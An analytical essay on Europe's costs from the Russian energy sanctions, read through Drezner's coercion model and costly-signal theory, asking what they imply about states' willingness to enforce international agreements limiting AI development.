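# Europe's energy costs in the Russia sanctions as evidence of resolve, and what they imply for enforcing AI agreements

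## Background: Russian energy, sanctions and the question about AI agreements

Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The European Union and its allies responded with sanctions, which are economic penalties that one state or group of states imposes on another to punish or change its conduct. The EU still relied on Russian energy when it imposed them. Two months into the war, Wilson and Boehm (2022) described Russia as Europe's largest supplier of coal, oil and gas in *EU gas storage and LNG capacity as responses to the war*, a briefing for the European Parliament.

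Many observers had expected this dependence to hold Europe back. *Russia Was Prepared to Withstand Sanctions* (2022), an article in the economics newsletter The Overshoot, argued early that year that cutting Russia out of the world financial system would wreck its economy but also force Europeans to slash their energy use, while milder sanctions would protect Europe's supply but achieve less. That spring, a blog of the Kennan Institute, an American research centre on Russia, described the EU as "too weak" to punish Russia immediately through energy. Moscow seems to have reasoned similarly. Just before the invasion, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, told Russia's Security Council that Western states would eventually propose to resume relations. Germany was central to that hope. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *One year after how Putin got Germany wrong* (2023), Russia expected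 Berlin to go no further than rhetoric and economic sanctions, and eventually to defer to Russian dominance in Eastern Europe.

Germany kept buying Russian gas when it could have banned it. Russia cut the supply in the summer of 2022, but the sanctions stayed in force. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Putin the Green?* (2023) concluded that by the start of 2023 Russia appeared to have lost its "energy war on Europe". European governments tried to avoid losing energy, then held firm once Russia had inflicted the loss. The case would be strong evidence that states will accept losses to enforce a rule if these governments had deliberately given up a huge amount of energy to punish Russia. What they did is evidence of something narrower.

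### How much Europe depended on Russia

Germany had the largest economy in the EU and one of the heaviest commitments to Russian gas. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023), a retrospective, reproduces the figures from which the German debate started. The three economists had argued in March 2022 that Germany could manage without Russian gas. "Primary energy" means energy in its raw form, before it is converted into electricity or motor fuel.

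| Source | Share of Germany's primary energy, 2021 | Share of that source coming from Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 31.8% | 34% |
| Natural gas | 26.7% | 55% |
| Coal | 17.9% | 26% |
| All sources | 100% | 30% |

Multiplying the columns splits the 30% into about 15 points from gas, 11 from oil and fewer than 5 from coal. The 55% is for 2020. The share slipped in 2021, when Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, was holding back deliveries, but it was still more than half.

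The International Energy Agency's *10-Point Plan to Reduce the European Union's Reliance on Russian Natural Gas* (2022), published days after the invasion, reports that the EU as a whole imported 155 billion cubic metres of Russian gas in 2021, some 140 billion by pipeline and 15 billion by ship. This was around 45% of the EU's gas imports and almost 40% of the gas it used.

Other published percentages differ mostly because they use different denominators. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2022) cites 41% of EU gas imports, which covers only pipeline gas in a single quarter of 2021. The IEA's *Russian supplies to global energy markets* (2022) gives 32% for the same year, as a share of total gas demand in the EU and the United Kingdom together. By that measure, dependence on Russian gas had grown from 25% in 2009.

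Europe's dependence on Russian gas had grown even after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The Overshoot calculated that EU countries imported about 135 billion cubic metres of Russian gas in 2013 and 166 billion in 2019, a rise of 23%, and that Russia's share of all the energy they used rose from 16.5% to 18.5%. Because Europe had bought more Russian gas after the first invasion, Moscow could reasonably have expected a timid response to a second.

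Russia needed the trade too. About three quarters of its gas exports went to the EU in 2019, according to the same newsletter, and the European Parliamentary Research Service notes that oil and gas paid for just over a third of the Russian federal budget in 2021. New pipelines to other customers would have taken years to build. Still, a government short of revenue can borrow or draw on savings for a while, but a household without heating in winter has fewer options. About 30% of EU households heat with gas, according to the Council of the EU's *Where does the EU's gas come from?*.

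### Why gas was harder to replace than oil or coal

Oil and coal can travel by ship, so a buyer who loses one supplier can pay more to order from another and unload the cargo in the same port. But gas pipelines connect particular fields to particular customers. Replacing pipeline gas takes either another pipeline with spare capacity or liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas that exporters cool to a liquid and ship in special tankers to terminals that warm it back into gas.

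Germany's Russian gas came mainly through two pipelines, Nord Stream 1 under the Baltic Sea and Yamal across Poland. Moll and colleagues note that the country had no terminal for importing LNG. Wilson and Boehm found a similar problem across the continent, where most of the pipeline network existed to bring in Russian gas and terminals and storage sites were unevenly spread.

The IEA put the EU's total LNG terminal capacity at more than 200 billion cubic metres a year, which was more than all the gas Russia delivered. But much of Spain's capacity could not help the rest of Europe, because the pipelines between Spain and France were too small, and European buyers had to compete with buyers in Asia for cargoes. The IEA estimated that the EU could in theory import another 60 billion cubic metres of LNG in the near term, but its plan counted on only 20 billion, because going further would have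 meant an exceptionally tight market and very high prices. Its full list of measures, including lower thermostats and delayed nuclear closures, would have replaced somewhat more than 50 billion cubic metres of Russian gas within a year. Burning more coal and oil in power stations would have raised that to just over 80 billion. About 70 billion cubic metres, nearly half of what Russia had been delivering, would still have had to come from Russia.

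Europeans use most of their gas in winter and fill underground stores in summer to prepare. Gazprom controlled several of these stores, including Rehden, the largest in Germany, and Moll and colleagues write that it deliberately kept Rehden almost empty in 2021. Europe therefore had low reserves as well as a dominant supplier when the war began. Some chemical plants also use gas as a raw material as well as a fuel, and the IEA saw little scope for them to use less of it without making fewer chemicals.

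Replacement was still possible despite these physical constraints. Germany could import gas through its neighbours, and it later received American LNG that had landed at Dutch terminals. But in the spring of 2022, most governments believed the constraints made gas the one Russian export that Europe could not quickly do without at a tolerable price.

### Terms

The *sender* of a sanction is the state or coalition that imposes it, and the *target* is the state it is imposed on. In 2022 the EU was a sender and Russia was the target. The *sender cost* is the loss that a sanction, or the target's retaliation, causes the states that impose it. If Russia cuts gas deliveries in response to sanctions and a German glassworks has to pay more for its gas as a result, the extra expense is part of Germany's sender cost.

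A *counter-sanction* is an economic measure that the target takes against the sender. In an early example, in spring 2022, Gazprom stopped gas deliveries to Poland and Bulgaria because they refused to pay in roubles. The demand for roubles contradicted the contracts and threatened to undermine the financial sanctions.

*Resolve* is the willingness to keep accepting losses for what is at stake. A government shows it by keeping sanctions in force through a cold winter even though it has reason to think lifting them would restore the gas supply. Resolve differs from capacity, since a rich state may be able to bear a loss and still decide that the cause does not justify it.

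*Perceived threat* is how dangerous a government or public believes another state's conduct to be for itself, whether or not that belief is accurate. Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, expressed such a belief in a November 2026 interview. According to Kommersant's *ЕК* (2026), a Russian news report, he said the EU would not trust Russia even after a peace settlement and would never again import its gas.

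### Three costs that are easy to merge

The total that Europeans paid for energy after February 2022 mixes costs with quite different causes, so it is not the price of standing up to Russia.

An *embargo* is a sender's own ban on imports from the target. Its cost is the higher price of substitutes or the output that firms no longer produce, and a government that imposes an embargo chooses this cost knowingly. For most of the war, the EU had no general ban on Russian gas. Its governments gave final approval to one only on 26 January 2026, as S&P Global's *EU grants final approval to end Russian gas, LNG imports* (2026) reported, and it takes effect in stages. LNG under existing long-term contracts stays legal until 1 January 2027, and European buyers have made full use of the time. They spent €10.2 billion on Russian Arctic gas in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Euronews' *EU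 spends €10.2 billion on Russian Arctic gas ahead of import ban* (2026). UNN's *The EU spent more than €10 billion on Russian gas* (2026) reports that this was nearly €3 billion more than in all of 2025. Total gas imports from Russia had already fallen a long way, to 36 billion cubic metres in 2025 by the Council of the EU's figures, but a good part of the cost that Europe chose for itself was still to come.

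With retaliation, by contrast, the sanctioned country decides how much gas to withhold and when, and the countries that imposed the sanctions decide only whether to give in. Re: Russia (2022), an analysis from October of that year, describes a series of Russian supply cuts under various pretexts, some of them fairly credible, and takes Vladimir Putin's own remarks as confirmation that the cuts were a response to European sanctions and arms deliveries to Ukraine. Moll and colleagues recount that while Russia was cutting off some countries, it offered Germany gas through Nord Stream 2, a newly built pipeline that had never opened. Germany could have taken the gas and accepted the political consequences, but it did without. This is evidence of resolve to withstand pressure, which is different from willingness to take on a loss voluntarily.

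War and world markets raise Europe's energy costs regardless of what its governments decide about Russia. European gas cost less than €20 per megawatt-hour at the beginning of 2021. It reached almost €100 that October and almost €150 in December, two months before the invasion and the sanctions that followed it. Gazprom contributed to the rise by withholding close to 20% of its usual pipeline flows, but sanctions that did not yet exist cannot have caused it. By the time the IEA published its plan, EU governments had already committed around €55 billion to shield vulnerable consumers from high energy prices. Prices rose again in 2026. UNN's *The EU increased spending on Russian Arctic LNG to €8.7 billion* (2026) put the benchmark European gas price at €86.79 per megawatt-hour in October, more than double its level before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

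In practice the three are hard to separate. When Russia withholds gas, European buyers bid for LNG, the world price rises, and a household's bill in Lyon does not show how much of it is due to Gazprom and how much to demand in Asia. Dividing it up requires a contestable estimate of what prices would have been otherwise. The division matters a great deal for judging resolve, but not for every purpose. In their March 2022 study, the German economists deliberately left open whether an embargo or a Russian cut-off would end the supply, because a factory without gas is in the same position either way.

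### The question about AI agreements

Some researchers want states to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by treaty because they fear systems that people could not control. Such a treaty would need states willing to punish a powerful violator at their own expense. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. It would prohibit training runs, the computations that produce an AI model, above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and it relies on sanctions and visa bans before any harsher step. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) finds sanctions in much of the existing literature, and eva b, writing on the forum LessWrong, proposes penalties that escalate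 to broad embargoes and full economic isolation. A post by MIRI's governance team offers North Korea and Iran as precedents, but neither ever had the hold over its punishers that Russia had over Germany. The states able to commit a serious breach of an AI agreement would mostly be large economies, the United States and China first among them, and punishing one of those would badly hurt the countries imposing the penalties. Europe in 2022 is therefore the closer comparison. There has been no direct test, and the eight agreements whose enforcement and verification measures are compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) are all proposals. Washington and Beijing agreed on a dialogue and incident channel in September 2026, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these have no means of enforcement or verification. VOA's *US, China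 leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for "super intelligence", is Washington's current term for AI) reports that this later understanding appears in no written statement. An *AI violation* here means a state's breach of an agreement that limits AI development, such as a secret training run above the permitted size. The question is whether governments that learned of one would accept losses on the scale of Europe's to punish it.

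## Theory: when bearing a cost shows resolve

Long before 2022, political scientists were asking why states accept losses to punish other states and what outsiders can learn from it. The international relations scholar Daniel Drezner developed the model that best fits the European case. It explains why a state might sanction a rival at heavy cost to itself and why the rival would probably not give way.

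### Drezner's coercion game

*The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) defines economic coercion as a threat or act by a sender to disrupt trade or finance with a target unless the target accepts a stated political demand. It models coercion as a game with at most three moves. The sender first decides whether to threaten the target. If it does, the target either offers a concession or refuses. If the target refuses, the sender can back down or carry out the threat. Carrying it out leads to *deadlock*, in which both sides lose the trade and the sender does not get what it demanded.

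Each player reasons backwards from the last move. A target that expects the sender to back down has no reason to concede, so a threat works only if the sender prefers deadlock to backing down. The target's offer then depends on how much deadlock would hurt it. The cost of deadlock is an opportunity cost, meaning the loss compared with what the state would otherwise have had.

The other factor is *conflict expectations*, or how many future disputes the two states expect to have with each other. The book's second chapter, *A model of economic coercion*, assumes that governments act as single rational decision-makers, and that states expecting frequent disputes care more about their reputation for toughness and about how their gains compare with the other state's. A state that concedes to an ally loses little beyond what it concedes, but a concession to an adversary also gives the adversary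 something it can use in the next dispute.

A simplified version of the arithmetic shows what follows. These are not Drezner's own equations, and the numbers are invented. Let *s* be the sender's loss in deadlock and *t* the target's loss. Let *w* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that each side puts on the other's gains and losses. Allies have a *w* near 0 because they care mostly about their own position. Adversaries have a *w* near 1 because they count the other side's loss as almost as good as a gain of their own. The sender then prefers deadlock to dropping the matter if

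*w* × *t* > *s*

Suppose that whatever the target concedes is worth as much to the sender as to the target. Then the largest concession the target would make to avoid deadlock is

(*t* − *w* × *s*) / (1 + *w*)

A higher *w* makes the sender's condition easier to meet and the target's concession smaller. The table gives Drezner's predictions in words and the formula's result in brackets.

| | Few disputes expected (*w* = 0.1) | Many disputes expected (*w* = 0.9) |
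|---|---|---|
| Target loses far more than sender (*t* = 3, *s* = 0.2) | Significant concessions (2.7) | Moderate concessions (1.5) |
| Target loses slightly more than sender (*t* = 1.2, *s* = 1) | No threat | Minor concessions (0.2) |

In the bottom right cell, a sender imposes sanctions even though it loses nearly as much as the target and gets almost nothing in return. The same sender would not even threaten an ally on those terms. Drezner (1998) calls this a paradox in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, since senders get the best results when they care least about reputation and relative gains. His statistical tests strongly supported the model.

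One of the book's case studies compares American efforts to stop South Korea's nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s with efforts to stop North Korea's in the 1990s. Refusing would have cost the two countries roughly the same. South Korea did not see the United States as a threat and gave way, while North Korea expected many more disputes with Washington and would not agree to all the demands without substantial compensation. Other chapters cover Russia's economic pressure on the fourteen other former Soviet states in the 1990s. Russia coerced its adversaries more often and at greater cost to itself, but its allies conceded more.

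The model correctly predicts that, after February 2022, European governments would tolerate expensive sanctions and Russia would concede little, because both sides now expected many disputes. The model also works with the roles reversed. When Russia cut the gas, it became the sender and gave up export revenue. Its targets feared what a concession would lead to and did not make one.

The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the model takes conflict expectations as given. Drezner concedes in the book that a sanctions dispute might change them, and that countries which are neither formal allies nor long-standing rivals, as Germany and Russia were in 2021, are hard to classify without using the outcome to choose the label. If expectations are judged to have been high only after the invasion, the model will appear to work. A better test would be whether the European states that feared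 Russia most also accepted the highest costs.

If the model is right, though, how much cost a state will bear to impose sanctions depends on its relationship with the offender as well as on the offence. A state could accept high costs to punish a rival for breaching an AI agreement, but respond to the same breach by an ally with only a diplomatic complaint.

### Costly signals

Governments have a reason to exaggerate their resolve, since they never have to carry out a threat that the target believes. A *costly signal* is an act that convinces others because a less committed state would not accept its cost. Sechser explains in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy* that if a threat cost nothing, anyone would make it, so the target would learn nothing from it.

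Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways for leaders to show resolve. They can *sink costs* by doing something expensive at the outset that they can't recover, such as mobilising troops. Or they can *tie their hands* by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through. Fearon's main example of tying hands is the "audience cost", the punishment that voters at home inflict on a leader who makes a public threat and then retreats. The idea of tying hands goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. According to Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, Schelling was studying in the 1950s how the United States could credibly threaten war over distant interests, and his answer was to make backing out difficult or impossible.

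Europe did some of each. A government that pays for a gas import terminal to do without Russian gas has sunk a cost. When the EU's energy commissioner says publicly that Europe will never buy Russian gas again, he makes a later return to Gazprom more embarrassing, and a legal ban makes it harder still. The high gas bills of 2022 don't fit either type neatly, because Europeans paid them month by month and a government could at any time have tried to end them sooner by offering Moscow a deal.

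Real acts often mix the two types, which weakens the signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops costs money and also improves the chance of winning a war. In his model, a state can therefore bluff by mobilising, which the simpler models had ruled out. Similarly, a gas terminal costs money but makes the next cut-off easier to bear, so a government with little interest in punishing Russia might build one as insurance.

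The evidence for how much costly signals achieve is weaker than the logic. *Cheap Threats*, a 2016 book by Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, argues that American threats lost their force once the United States made war cheap for itself with drones, contractors and deficit spending. Chamberlain found that American threats succeeded 55% of the time during the Cold War and 25% afterwards. Those figures rest on 19 cases, and when Sechser reclassified three doubtful successes in his review of the book, the Cold War rate fell to 27%. He also asks why an adversary should doubt that a country will use a weapon that costs it nothing. The same question applies to cheap sanctions, because the target knows the sender can keep them up for decades.

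Sechser instead concludes from the American cases that a government making a special effort to shield its public from the costs of a conflict may be signaling that it could not bear them. European governments spent heavily to hold down energy bills, which an observer in Moscow could have taken as a sign of weakness. But a subsidy moves a cost from households to the public budget without removing it, and a government that borrows to keep voters' support through the winter may be preparing to hold out longer.

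Theorists disagree about whether a sender's own losses help it to win. *Costly Interference*, a game-theoretic paper, models sanctions as a mix of bargaining and a war of attrition, and finds that the target is more likely to give in when the sender's costs are higher. In Drezner's model, a sender with higher costs gets less from the target. His later statistical work on cases from 1914 to 1990 also found that targets conceded less when the sender's costs were higher, even after he allowed for how friendly the two states had been. This result doesn't settle the argument, since senders may accept the highest costs in the disputes that are hardest to win. Still, it means that Europe's losses could be good evidence of its resolve without having had much effect on Russia.

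### Wider coalitions and weaker results

Costly sanctions also send a signal to states that might join them. Sanctions usually have one leading sender, and other states are tempted to leave the work to it. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, argues that the leader wins them over with threats and side payments, which work only if the others believe them. They have more reason to believe a leader that has already adopted expensive sanctions or committed itself through an international institution, because it would suffer more from going back on its word. Martin examined 99 cases of sanctions since 1945 and found that costly measures were associated with high levels of international cooperation. Martin (1992), in *Coercive cooperation*, combined the same 99 cases with four case studies, including the American-led embargo on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe in the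 1980s, and concluded that institutions and the leader's willingness to bear heavy costs mattered most for credibility.

A serious offence could produce this association by itself, by making the leading state willing to bear higher costs and other states keener to join. The estimates are also imprecise. In the model that predicts how many countries take part, the 95% range extended down to a single country in every scenario Martin tabulated.

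Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, found that larger coalitions did not succeed more often, at least between 1914 and 1990. At least four earlier studies had found that cooperation was lowest in the successful cases, and no statistical test had found a significant positive relationship between cooperation and success. Larger coalitions did hurt their targets more, however. When nobody helped the leading state, the senders accounted for 18% of the target's trade on average, and the target's average loss was about 1% of its national product. When cooperation was significant, these averages rose to 56% and about 3.6%.

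Drezner tested several explanations. He found no sign that cooperation was more common in territorial disputes or between hostile states, as it should have been if states built coalitions mainly for disputes in which neither side will budge. Sanctions based on a principle that leaves no room for compromise, such as the inviolability of borders, did not last longer, which counts against the idea that coalitions rally around such principles. Smuggling could not be the main problem either, because the target's losses grew with the size of the coalition.

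The explanation that survived was backsliding, in which governments join a coalition and later leave it. The American grain embargo against the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan is an example. Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to exploit it. Within days the Soviets offered Argentina 25% more than the market price, and Argentina withdrew. Australia and Canada then began selling more grain too. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes in 1980, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office. A target that has seen this will be tempted to wait out the next set of sanctions. Medvedev was making a similar bet in his prediction on the eve of the invasion of Ukraine.

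International organisations seem to make sanctions coalitions less likely to break up. They reassure each member that the others are holding firm, pass money to wavering members, and give governments an excuse to resist lobbies at home. In Drezner's regressions, each step up in cooperation lowered the predicted size of the target's concession by 0.59 points when no organisation backed the sanctions. An organisation's backing added 0.92 points per step, for a net gain of about 0.3, but Drezner does not report whether that gain differs reliably from zero. Only 24 of the episodes had such backing. The EU is much more tightly bound than most organisations in the data, so his argument gives a reason to expect its sanctions to last. It also suggests that states that punished an AI violation without a standing body behind them would be more like the grain exporters of 1980.

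### Working back from a cost to a stake

Drezner calls resolve "an unobservable variable". Observers see only what a government chose and must infer from that how much it cared. The inference is sound if they compare the right quantities.

Suppose a government is considering an embargo. Let *V* be the value it places on its aim (the stake), *p* the amount by which the embargo would raise the chance of achieving that aim, and *C* the cost the government expects. It will choose the embargo only if *p* × *V* is greater than *C*, so anyone who sees the embargo can infer that *V* is greater than *C* / *p*.

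Suppose a government expects an embargo to cost it €60 billion and to make the target 20 percentage points more likely to withdraw its troops. If it goes ahead, a withdrawal must be worth more than €300 billion to it, since a fifth of anything less would not cover the €60 billion. A mild winter may then cut the loss to €20 billion, or a pipeline failure may raise it to €120 billion. Neither outcome changes the inference, because the government didn't know the outcome when it decided. Had it believed an optimistic forecast of €10 billion, the same embargo would have shown only that a withdrawal was worth more than €50 billion to it. The forecasts German ministers had in 2022 therefore matter as much as the losses statisticians measured later.

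A refusal is harder to interpret. A government that rejects the embargo shows that *p* × *V* was less than *C*, but it may have cared little about the aim, feared a very large loss, or doubted that an embargo would change anything. Germany's 2022 decision not to ban Russian gas is compatible with a high *V* and a low *p*.

*V* must also include everything the government gains from the embargo. Ministers may impose sanctions to satisfy voters or impress an ally, and then the cost they accept reflects how much they value votes or the alliance as well as how much they fear the target. Losses already suffered don't measure a government's current resolve. A government that renews sanctions after two bad winters shows that it thinks the stake still justifies the losses it expects from then on.

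Retaliation calls for a different comparison, between going without the gas and meeting the target's demands to restore it. Suppose the government expects to lose another €100 billion if the cut-off continues, and thinks there is a 60% chance that the gas would return if it lifted sanctions as the target demands. Conceding would then save it €60 billion on average. If it holds out, it shows that conceding would have cost it more than €60 billion, counting the anger of its allies, the harm to the country under attack and the likelihood of further demands.

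If the government thought there was only a 20% chance of getting the gas back, conceding would save it €20 billion on average, and holding out would show only that it considered conceding worse than losing €20 billion. A supplier with a bad reputation is easier to defy, so defying it is weaker evidence of resolve. By 2022 Gazprom had given its customers plenty of reasons to distrust it.

A government can consistently refuse to impose a loss on itself and yet endure the same loss when its supplier imposes it. Suppose it values the target's withdrawal at €300 billion and believes an embargo would raise the chance of withdrawal by 20 percentage points. The embargo is then worth €60 billion to it, so it will refuse one that it expects to cost €100 billion. But if the supplier causes the same €100 billion loss by cutting the gas, and the government judges that conceding would cost it €150 billion,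 it will hold out. Germany behaved roughly this way in 2022.

Part of a loss from retaliation may still count as chosen. If ministers imposed financial sanctions believing there was a 30% chance of a €100 billion reprisal, they accepted an expected loss of €30 billion. The evidence for European resolve would be stronger if records showed that governments took the danger of a cut-off seriously in February 2022 and went ahead anyway.

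### Threats that worked

Imposed sanctions are a biased sample of attempts at economic coercion. A target that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has good reason to concede as soon as it hears a credible threat. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, concludes that most successes should therefore come at the threat stage, before any sanction takes effect. If 45 of 60 threats succeed at once, and 3 of the other 15 targets give in after the sender imposes sanctions, a researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will report a success rate of 20%, although 80% of all targets conceded.

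The bias on the sender's side runs the other way. Martin notes that if no state is willing to lead, nobody imposes sanctions and the case never enters the data. The data therefore omit offences that went unpunished because punishment looked too expensive, which makes senders look more willing to bear costs than they generally are. The best-known cases are also unrepresentative. Drezner observed that they usually involve adversaries, who quarrel in public, while pressure between allies tends to be quiet. Europe's response in 2022 is famous partly because it was so costly. The sample should also include the EU's growing purchases of Russian gas after the seizure of Crimea in 2014, which analysts who want evidence of resolve rarely cite.

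For a treaty, the most important threat is one that prevents a violation, but such a threat leaves little evidence. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026) build a model of trade, diplomacy and war between Russia and Ukraine, and use it to estimate how the probability of a full-scale war would have changed if Russia had been threatened in 2021 with the 2024 sanctions package. They assume the threat would have been credible, which would have required Moscow to believe that Germany could do without Russian gas.

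## The policy record: what Europe banned, what it exempted and who cut the gas

Western leaders warned Russia in late 2021 that invading Ukraine would bring severe sanctions. Less than a week after the invasion began, the EU froze the reserves that Russia's central bank held in Europe, but it kept buying Russian gas. EU governments adopted a ban on importing the gas more than three and a half years later, after Russia itself had cut off most of the supply.

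### Sanctions that spared energy

Germany made its first move on 22 February 2022, two days before the invasion, when Chancellor Olaf Scholz halted the approval of Nord Stream 2. Putin had recognised two Russian-backed regions of eastern Ukraine as independent states the day before. The new pipeline could have carried 55 billion cubic metres a year, as much as Nord Stream 1. Five European energy companies had helped Gazprom to finance it, and two of them, Uniper and Wintershall Dea, each wrote off about €1 billion. Scholz gave up a future supply without reducing the gas that Germany was already receiving.

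The EU then adopted three packages of sanctions in little more than a week. They froze the reserves of Russia's central bank and barred seven Russian banks from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange international payments. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank kept their access because European buyers paid for energy through them. Scholz said on 7 March that Europe had deliberately left energy out of the sanctions because it then had no other way to secure energy for heating, electricity and industry.

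The exemption suggests that governments took the danger of losing Russian gas seriously from the start. But they designed the sanctions to avoid that loss, so they may have thought a cut-off fairly unlikely. Germany activated the early-warning stage of its gas emergency plan only on 30 March, in a dispute over the currency of payment. From then on, at least, it kept the sanctions knowing that it could lose Russian gas.

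At Versailles on 11 March, European leaders agreed to "gradually decrease and eventually fully eliminate" their dependence on Russian energy, in the words of *Regulation (EU) 2026/261* (2026), the European Union law that eventually banned Russian gas. The promise was not legally binding. The European Commission, the EU's executive, followed it in May with REPowerEU, a plan that relied on other suppliers, lower demand and more renewable energy.

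### Coal and oil

The EU banned Russian coal first, on 8 April, days after Russian troops had left Bucha, near Kyiv, where they had killed hundreds of civilians. Buyers had until 10 August to wind down their contracts, a month longer than the Commission had first proposed. The Commission expected the ban to cost Russia about €8 billion a year. Europe had to find other exporters when coal was already expensive, but ships could bring their coal to the same ports.

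Oil took longer. The Commission proposed a ban on 4 May, but sanctions need the consent of all 27 governments, and Hungary held out for most of the month. The compromise of 3 June banned crude oil arriving by sea from 5 December 2022, and refined products such as diesel from 5 February 2023. Crude from the Druzhba pipeline stayed legal with no end date, which protected Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. Germany and Poland also used Druzhba but promised to stop by the end of 2022. Bulgaria could keep importing crude by sea until the end of 2024.

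The oil ban is the clearest example of a large cost that Europe chose in 2022. Germany had relied on Russian oil only somewhat less than on Russian gas, but it gave up the oil, with six months' notice to find other cargoes, and kept the gas. The European Commission's *REPowerEU Roadmap* reports that Russia's share of EU oil imports fell from 27% at the start of 2022 to 2%, with only two countries still buying. Hoisch and Norways (2026), writing for S&P Global, name Hungary and Slovakia among the last buyers. They also report that Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, won an exemption from American sanctions on two Russian oil companies in November 2025. Analysts had thought those sanctions could halve the crude reaching the two countries.

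The June package also barred European companies from insuring or financing tankers that carried Russian oil anywhere in the world. European insurers dominate that business, and the American government feared that the ban would keep enough oil off the market to raise world prices sharply. The G7 countries, the EU and Australia therefore agreed on a price cap. From 5 December 2022 they let their companies handle Russian crude as long as the buyer paid no more than $60 a barrel. Poland had argued for a cap of about $30. The governments wanted to cut Russia's income while keeping its oil on the market, so they softened the ban before it had taken effect. The EU lowered its cap to $47.60 in September 2025.

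### How Russia cut the gas

Russia had interrupted supplies before. According to the preamble to the European Union's regulation, gas stopped flowing through Ukraine in January 2009 and some member states received none for nearly 14 days. The preamble also cites Russia's 2014 reduction in deliveries to countries that had announced they would supply Ukraine. This is the EU's account, and Moscow blamed Ukraine for the 2009 stoppage. Still, any minister who approved sanctions in February 2022 could have known this history.

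Russia's pressure on gas buyers in 2022 began with a decree, signed by Putin on 31 March, that required buyers in "unfriendly" countries to open accounts at Gazprombank, which would convert their euros into roubles. Several of the largest buyers, including Eni of Italy, opened the accounts, and the Commission's guidance left them room to do so. Gazprom cut off buyers who refused, starting with Poland and Bulgaria on 27 April, followed by Finland on 21 May and, around the end of May, the main Dutch trader, GasTerra, and Denmark's Ørsted. Russia also imposed sanctions on the company that owned the Polish section of the Yamal pipeline, which closed that route to Germany.

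Nord Stream 1 was now Germany's main source of Russian gas, and Gazprom shut it down in stages over eleven weeks. In mid-June it cut the flow to 40% of capacity and blamed sanctions for holding up a turbine under repair in Canada. On 27 July, after ten days of annual maintenance and a brief return to 40%, it cut the flow to 20%. On 31 August it stopped the flow for what it called three days of maintenance. It then said it had found an oil leak and never restarted the pipeline.

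The technical explanation is hard to believe. Canada waived its sanctions in July to release the turbine, at Germany's request and over Ukraine's protests, but Gazprom would not take delivery. Gazprom could have sent more gas through Ukraine while it dealt with any fault under the Baltic, but did not. In June 2024 an arbitration tribunal awarded Uniper, Germany's largest importer of Russian gas, more than €13 billion for gas that Gazprom had failed to deliver.

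On 2 September the G7's finance ministers agreed to cap the price of Russian oil, and hours later Gazprom announced that Nord Stream 1 would stay shut. Three days later Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, tied the return of full supplies to the lifting of sanctions. European governments went ahead with the cap and kept adding sanctions. In July they had already agreed to use 15% less gas over the winter, a sacrifice they chose so that they would not have to give in.

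European governments did bend on smaller things. German and Italian importers paid in the way Putin demanded, and Berlin asked an ally to make an exception to its own sanctions in the hope of getting more gas. These concessions did Ukraine little direct harm. They suggest that European governments would make some concessions to keep the gas flowing, but would not give up the sanctions or their support for Ukraine.

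On 26 September 2022 explosions under the Baltic Sea wrecked three of the four Nord Stream lines. A man has faced charges over the sabotage in a German court since mid-2026, but who ordered it is still disputed. The pipelines were delivering no gas at the time, so Europe lost no current supply, but it lost the easiest way of getting the gas back. On 12 October Putin offered to send gas through the surviving Nord Stream 2 line, and Germany refused.

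### Tankers kept coming

EU sanctions still allowed Europeans to buy unlimited amounts of Russian LNG. *End of Russian gas imports to the EU*, an analysis by the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, found that these imports remained higher than before the war and that most cargoes landed in Belgium, France and Spain. Total imports of Russian gas rebounded by 18% in 2024, which The Kyiv Independent's *'Structural shift'* (2026) attributes largely to LNG. Russia's share of Belgium's imported energy is now higher than before the invasion, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium under pressure as EU gives final green light* (2026). Ships from Russia brought 18.3% of the gas Belgium imported in 2025, and some of that gas went on to Germany and the Netherlands.

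The EU first restricted Russian LNG in June 2024, in its fourteenth sanctions package. From March 2025, the package banned European ports from transferring Russian cargoes to other ships for buyers outside the EU, but Europeans could still buy the gas for themselves.

Ukraine closed one of the last pipeline routes for Russian gas when it refused to renew a 2019 transit contract. Gas had crossed the country under that contract through almost three years of war, until the flow stopped on 1 January 2025. TurkStream, which runs under the Black Sea to Turkey, then became the only pipeline still carrying Russian gas to the EU. OSW lists Greece, Hungary and Slovakia as its remaining customers.

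EU governments agreed to ban Russian LNG only in October 2025, in their nineteenth package of sanctions. Short-term contracts had to end within six months and long-term contracts by 1 January 2027. OSW attributes the delay to disagreement among the member states. Slovakia did not object to the substance of several earlier packages, but made its consent conditional on guarantees about Russian oil and gas.

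### Why the gas ban became trade law

By then the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the governments vote, were considering a second ban, which covered pipeline gas as well as LNG. The Commission had avoided proposing it as a sanction because sanctions fall under foreign policy, where any single government can block a decision. The regulation rests instead on the treaty articles for energy and trade, which require a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

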